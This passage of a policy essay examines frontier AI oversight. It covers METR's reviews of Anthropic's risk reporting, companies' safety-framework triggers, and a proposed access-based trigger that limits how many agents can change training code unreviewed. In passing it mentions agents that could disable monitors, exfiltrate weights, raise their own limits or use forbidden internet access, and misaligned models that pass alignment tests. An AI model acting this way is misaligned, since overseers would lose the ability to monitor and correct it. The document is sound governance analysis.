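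METR has nonetheless published findings critical of Anthropic's risk reporting. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of the staff survey behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later the same month.

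So METR is willing to contradict Anthropic on a central question at an awkward time. But readers see only the criticism that an assessor publishes, and METR says it dropped some smaller points. Another assessor, with less money or a single large client, might drop more.

Better contracts would remove some of the pressure. Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded researchers drop the veto and let METR criticise redactions publicly. A contract could also require the company to announce an assessment at the start, so that a withdrawal would be visible, and let the assessor list every request for evidence the company refused. The company could still decline to renew the contract when it runs out.

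A legal duty to allow outside review would go further. The committee's analysis of SB 813 describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them and to show that evaluator the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate, and could generally publish concerns about the developer's conduct. A developer could then no longer avoid scrutiny by refusing to give evaluators access, but because it would hire the evaluator, it could still replace a harsh one with a mild one. A regulator could prevent that by assigning evaluators itself, or by requiring developers to explain publicly why they changed evaluators.

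Giving a government assessor the right to read the redacted evidence would also address McCandlish's worry. Competitors still wouldn't see the roadmap, and someone other than METR could confirm that the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

The assessor and the company can also settle most of the sensitive decisions about access figures before anyone knows the result. They can publish the definitions, the source of the population, the sample size and what will count as an exception, and promise to publish the number of exceptions whatever it is. If the assessor later finds three unapproved changes to evaluation code, the assessor has to report them.

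## Should access figures trigger action under safety frameworks?

If an auditor confirms that three changes to a company's evaluation code went live without human approval, the company's next steps depend mainly on its published frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a framework with escalation triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require the company to take a stated step, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release.

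Nearly all of these triggers depend on what a model can do. None of the four companies appears to have published a trigger based on how many agents can change its training code or how much of those agents' work people check.

### What sets off action now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,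 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows a capability trigger that assumes access. In September 2026 the company placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The classification therefore doesn't depend on which tools OpenAI's own agents have.

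One of OpenAI's monitoring rules comes closer to an access trigger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it sets a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing the agent during training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The rule's scope therefore depends on both capability and access to tools. But OpenAI extended the rule to all of Astra's tool use because of a finding about capability, not because Astra's permissions had grown.

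OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, mentions access more directly. Before each stage of a model's life, OpenAI reviews whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access is therefore a factor in the decision, but the document doesn't set a level of access at which reviewers must say no. The question matters most when a model enters internal use. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can then let the model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring at that stage because the model is no longer sealed off.

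The headings of Anthropic's August risk report show that the company had recently revised the thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in an amended share prospectus (Form S-1) filed on 2 November, Anthropic said it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". By 19 November the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This AI-written Swedish article relays a Financial Times report and is weak evidence for the details.

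The research threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, so a company could reach it with all its agents in sealed clusters, or stay below it with hundreds of agents able to edit its monitors. The August report does cover access, in sections on the security of model weights, sealed test environments, the review of code changes and a review before internal deployment. It uses this information as evidence that the risk is acceptable. There is no sign in the report's headings that a change in access would itself require a new decision.

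The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this review for large-scale internal use. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from outcomes, such as a model enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. At the framework's most serious level, Meta stops development and limits access to a small group of experts. This restricts which people can use the model but does little to define what the model itself can reach. Either company may have revised its framework since.

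### A trigger that a company can remove

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a stronger trigger, which committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes this as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

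Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has nevertheless since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision counts in the company's favour, but nobody outside Anthropic could have required it. The company could revise an access trigger in a voluntary framework as it did the pause commitment, especially if the trigger began to slow it down while its rivals kept going.

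### The case for triggers based on access

The main argument for letting access figures trigger action is that harm depends on what an agent can reach as well as on what it can do. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) builds a policy on this idea. It separates properties of the model, such as its capabilities and tendencies, from three things people decide: where to deploy it, which tools and resources to give it, and what to permit it to do. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee a model's goals, but a company can change those three things now. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar point by plotting agents' autonomy against their permissions and resources. They place the most severe risk where both are high, and think companies are moving toward that combination quickly.

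Access limits also depend less on tests that models may be able to fool. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish the company's production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Limiting what a model can change protects a company even when it can't tell which kind of model it has.

Another weakness of capability thresholds is that a company usually crosses each one only once. After a model reaches a framework's top level, its rating cannot rise further, though the company may keep widening the model's permissions for months. Once Astra was at the Critical level, giving it write access to another system could not raise its rating, but a trigger based on access would still apply.

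The last part of the case is that permissions are easier to withdraw than abilities. OpenAI has withdrawn permissions several times. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access. After the September chatbot incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training without internet access, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

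These examples also show that "at once" is too optimistic. An administrator can delete a permission in seconds, but the work that relied on it stops too. Moving OpenAI's research to more secure environments took substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security, and many workloads had still not moved in August. Deleting a permission also doesn't always remove the access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its testing agents then found flaws in almost all of the remaining services that gave them some form of internet access, Business Standard reports.

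A trigger based only on granted permissions would therefore have missed the Hugging Face break-in. It would need to be paired with a rule that any confirmed use of forbidden access leads to a restriction. That rule would have required OpenAI to act in late May, when one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access.

### Who would act inside the company

Stix and colleagues proposed two bodies that could operate such triggers, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety framework through technical monitoring and human review. A usage policy would set tiers of access based on need, possibly with security clearances for the highest tiers.

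Those tiers apply to the people and systems that use an advanced model, so a company would have to extend them to the systems that its agents can change. Other industries offer some support for doing so. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens decide who may enter before any product launch, and Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recur in the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

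The two bodies could naturally divide the work, although Stix and colleagues' summary doesn't describe such a division. The team could watch the figures every day and handle small increases itself. The board could decide whether to restrict a large research programme, since managers whose projects depend on an agent have a reason to keep it running. Both bodies would still be part of the company. If the chief executive could overrule the board, as OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's recommendations, the trigger would depend on the chief executive's willingness to act on it.

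### Decisions that agents may never take

A company can also set the limit at zero for some decisions. Pistillo and colleagues call these "non-delegable", meaning that a person must take them however capable the agents become. Their examples include:

- approving an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
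- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- pausing or continuing work on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model.

Existing lists of AI research tasks are inadequate for this purpose. Pistillo and colleagues note that a list from the research organisation Epoch AI covers research choices, such as which experiment to run next, but omits safety decisions, such as whether to relax monitoring.

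In its November prospectus, Anthropic says only that it is considering such a rule, and does not name the decisions it would cover. Committing now would cause little disruption, because senior staff, committees and chief executives still make the most consequential choices. The disruption will grow as agents get faster and each wait for a person holds up more work, so a company that delays may find it harder to commit.

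Pistillo and colleagues include decisions to shut down agents or training runs among those a company might reserve for people. This makes sense where an agent might switch off a monitor or a rival's safety experiment. But if an agent is copying model weights out of the company, waiting for a person could be disastrous. A better rule would let ordinary software stop a run automatically under fixed conditions, but allow only a person to restart it. Decisions to raise a trigger's limit should also be reserved for people, since an agent that could raise the limit could make the trigger useless.

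### A three-step trigger

The following trigger is illustrative, and no company or regulator has proposed these levels. It uses one measure of what agents can change and one of whether people are keeping up with review. In this example, the company starts with 20 agents that can change live training code without a person's approval. An "escalated" flag is one that automated review has passed to a person.

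| Step | Agents able to change live training code without approval | Age of the oldest escalated flag | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review** | 30 or more | 3 days or more | The internal team explains the rise within a week and withdraws permissions that agents don't need |
| **Notify** | 40 or more | 7 days or more | The company tells its board and the regulator within 72 hours |
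| **Restrict** | 80 or more | 14 days or more | A person must approve every change to live training code |

Either measure alone can trigger any step. The company must also restrict access if both measures reach the "notify" level at the same time, because the combination of many powerful agents and slow review is worse than either one alone.

Suppose a new project raises the number of agents from 20 to 45 on day 1. The company passes the first two levels at once, so it has to explain the increase and notify its board and regulator, but the agents keep working. On day 10 an incident produces far more escalated flags than the staff can read, and by day 17 the oldest unread flag has waited a week. Both measures are now at the "notify" level, so the company has to restrict access. The 45 agents can still write and test code, but their changes wait for an engineer.

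The direct cost of requiring approval might be modest. In the earlier example, 600 agent-written changes to the training pipeline went live without review in one month. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to approve each change, the work would take 150 hours, or about one person's full-time job. Delays would probably cost more than the engineer's salary, because a training run might sit idle overnight waiting for approval.

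The rule also needs a condition for lifting the restriction. If access returned as soon as the oldest flag was less than 14 days old, it could switch on and off every few days. In this example, access returns only when every escalated flag has waited less than three days and a named person has signed the decision.

### When 5,000 flags arrive

The incident on day 10 is based on the case from Pistillo and colleagues in which 5,000 flags reach staff who review about 50 a week. The estimate of 100 weeks to clear them assumes that staffing stays the same and no other flags arrive. The second assumption makes the estimate too low. If 50 new flags arrive each week, the backlog never shrinks at the current review rate. With that many arrivals, staff who can review *c* flags a week, where *c* is more than 50, would need 5,000 ÷ (*c* − 50) weeks to clear it. That would be 50 weeks at triple the current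 rate (150 flags a week) and five weeks at 21 times the current rate (1,050 a week).

The first assumption makes the result too high, probably by a lot. Fifty a week is how many cases Anthropic's staff normally receive after automated filtering, and they may be able to read far more in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues are unsure whether even a faster review would keep up with a severe incident.

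Another 5,000 flags would add only 5% to the total Anthropic usually gets each week before automated review. The case is alarming only if a person has to review all 5,000, perhaps because the incident has given the company reason to distrust its automated review.

With that condition, the case is a good argument for restricting access before reviewers finish reading the flags. The trigger above would take effect after a week, when nearly all the flags were still unread. It would also give the company a strong reason to find more reviewers, because its agents would not get their access back until the backlog was gone.

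Removing an agent's permission prevents a whole category of changes, at least where the access controls hold. Software that blocks single actions would be less effective because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, agents can keep looking for a way around a block at machine speed.

### Objections and replies

The levels in the table are arbitrary. There is no important difference between 39 agents and 40, and no experiment shows that a flag becomes dangerous on its seventh day. Capability thresholds are at least based on a described harm, such as someone using a model's help to make a biological weapon.

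But a limit can be useful without marking a natural boundary. The computing and revenue thresholds in the state laws don't mark one either. Capability thresholds are also less firm than they seem. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in 2026, and METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. People can argue for months about whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated progress, but there is less to dispute in a count of agents. Because the levels are arbitrary, the first step after crossing one should take little work. An unnecessary review takes a few hours, so a company could start with rough levels and adjust them after a year. For a few permissions, such as an agent's ability to approve its own change to a monitor, the limit can be zero.

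Relabelling is harder to prevent. A company with 45 agents could send their changes to a script that approves everything, then list the script as the only holder of the permission. Its count would fall from 45 to one, although the same changes would still go live without a person seeing them. If the measure instead counted every agent that can get a change into the live code without human review, the count would stay at 45. An auditor could check by submitting a harmless change through one of the agents' accounts. But this solution works only if someone other than the company writes the definition. A company that openly adopts a narrow definition in its own framework hasn't made a false statement, so California's penalties for misleading claims might not apply.

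Targets also tend to distort the figures they rely on, which economists call Goodhart's law. Managers who want to stay below 40 agents could run 39 of them around the clock. Reviewers under pressure to keep the oldest flag below three days could close flags without reading them, which would make oversight worse than having no trigger. Counting agent-hours as well as agents would deal with the first tactic, and planting known failures among the flags would help catch the second. Each added check costs money and gives people something else to manipulate, so a trigger with 20 measures would probably work worse than one with three or four. Some of the distortion is welcome, though, such as managers withdrawing unused permissions just to keep the count down.

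The most serious objection is that wide access may be safe where monitoring is strong. Suppose each agent with write access makes one serious mistake a year. A company with 100 such agents whose checks miss 5% of mistakes would let five through, while a company with ten agents whose checks miss 60% would let six through. A limit on the number of agents would punish the first company, which has the better record, and might discourage it from spending on monitoring. OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring models in internal use rests on a similar judgement. Its monitoring has already added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

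The objection is right that a count alone is a poor limit. A company could instead multiply the number of agents by the share of planted flaws that its checks miss, and limit the result. With better monitoring, it could then run more agents under the same limit. But the planted flaws would have to be hard to find, and an agent that can disable the monitor should count as unmonitored.

Monitoring also helps much less with irreversible harm, such as the theft of model weights. Strict access limits therefore make most sense for weights and for the monitors themselves, while access to experiment code can reasonably grow as monitoring improves.

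### Who would enforce a trigger?

The company could act fastest. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's new "Control Room" can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. But the tool doesn't shorten the time before someone gives the order, and in the September chatbot incident, the run continued for more than two hours after a person began reviewing it. A trigger fixed in advance could shorten that time, because staff would not have to debate whether the evidence was strong enough. However, a company can waive its own rule, and outsiders may never hear about it.

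California's SB 53 could make the rule harder to waive. A large developer that put the trigger in its published framework and then ignored the "restrict" step would be violating the law. The developer could still change the rule first, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so the change would at least be public.

A bigger problem is that companies have begun to keep two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with laws such as SB 53 and with the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). According to this document, the older Preparedness Framework will still cover the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The attorney general might therefore be unable to enforce a trigger that appeared only in the older document,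 although a court could decide that both documents count.

Calvin criticizes Anthropic more sharply in the list that thezvi reproduces, describing the company's separate compliance framework as weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and as having no binding provisions on internal deployment. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the company manages risks from internal use, so a framework that left the subject out would seem to break the law. The more likely problem is that a company can comply by describing its process in general terms without committing to any particular step. Anyone who negotiates an access trigger should insist that it go into the framework the company files to comply with the law.

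The federal government might act in an emergency if Congress gave it the power. Two bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would do this, but neither has become law. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Emergency powers suit the last stage of an incident better than the first. The FRONTIER Act's power to restrict internal use would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and a rise from 20 to 45 agents falls far short of that. Even 5,000 unread flags might not qualify unless someone knew what was in them. Regular notices would still help, because an official who already knew about the 45 agents and the growing backlog would know which permissions to suspend. Without those notices, the only order the government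 could confidently give might be a full shutdown, which officials would be reluctant to impose on thin evidence.

| | What could prompt action | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company** | Any level it chooses | Seconds to days | It can waive or change the rule |
| **California, under SB 53** | A breach of the published framework | Months, after an investigation | The company writes the framework |
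| **Federal emergency powers** (proposed) | Under the FRONTIER Act, an imminent catastrophic risk | Possibly hours | The threshold is very high, and neither bill is law |

Amodei's proposal falls between the second and third rows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur reports that Amodei's plan would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step if the risk were unacceptable. This would go further than SB 53, which gives California no power to stop internal use. Calvin had criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress for seeming to set an enormously high bar for the executive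 branch to block an AI system. The details of any new text will therefore matter more than the principle.

Amodei's plan, as Mathur describes it, applies before training or internal deployment begins, but an agent's permissions can grow long after that approval. To cover this growth, a law would have to require a new assessment when access passed a set level, or let a regulator add that requirement to every company's framework. A regulator could do the latter under the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company could then choose how to meet the requirement, but could no longer remove it when a competitor pulled ahead.
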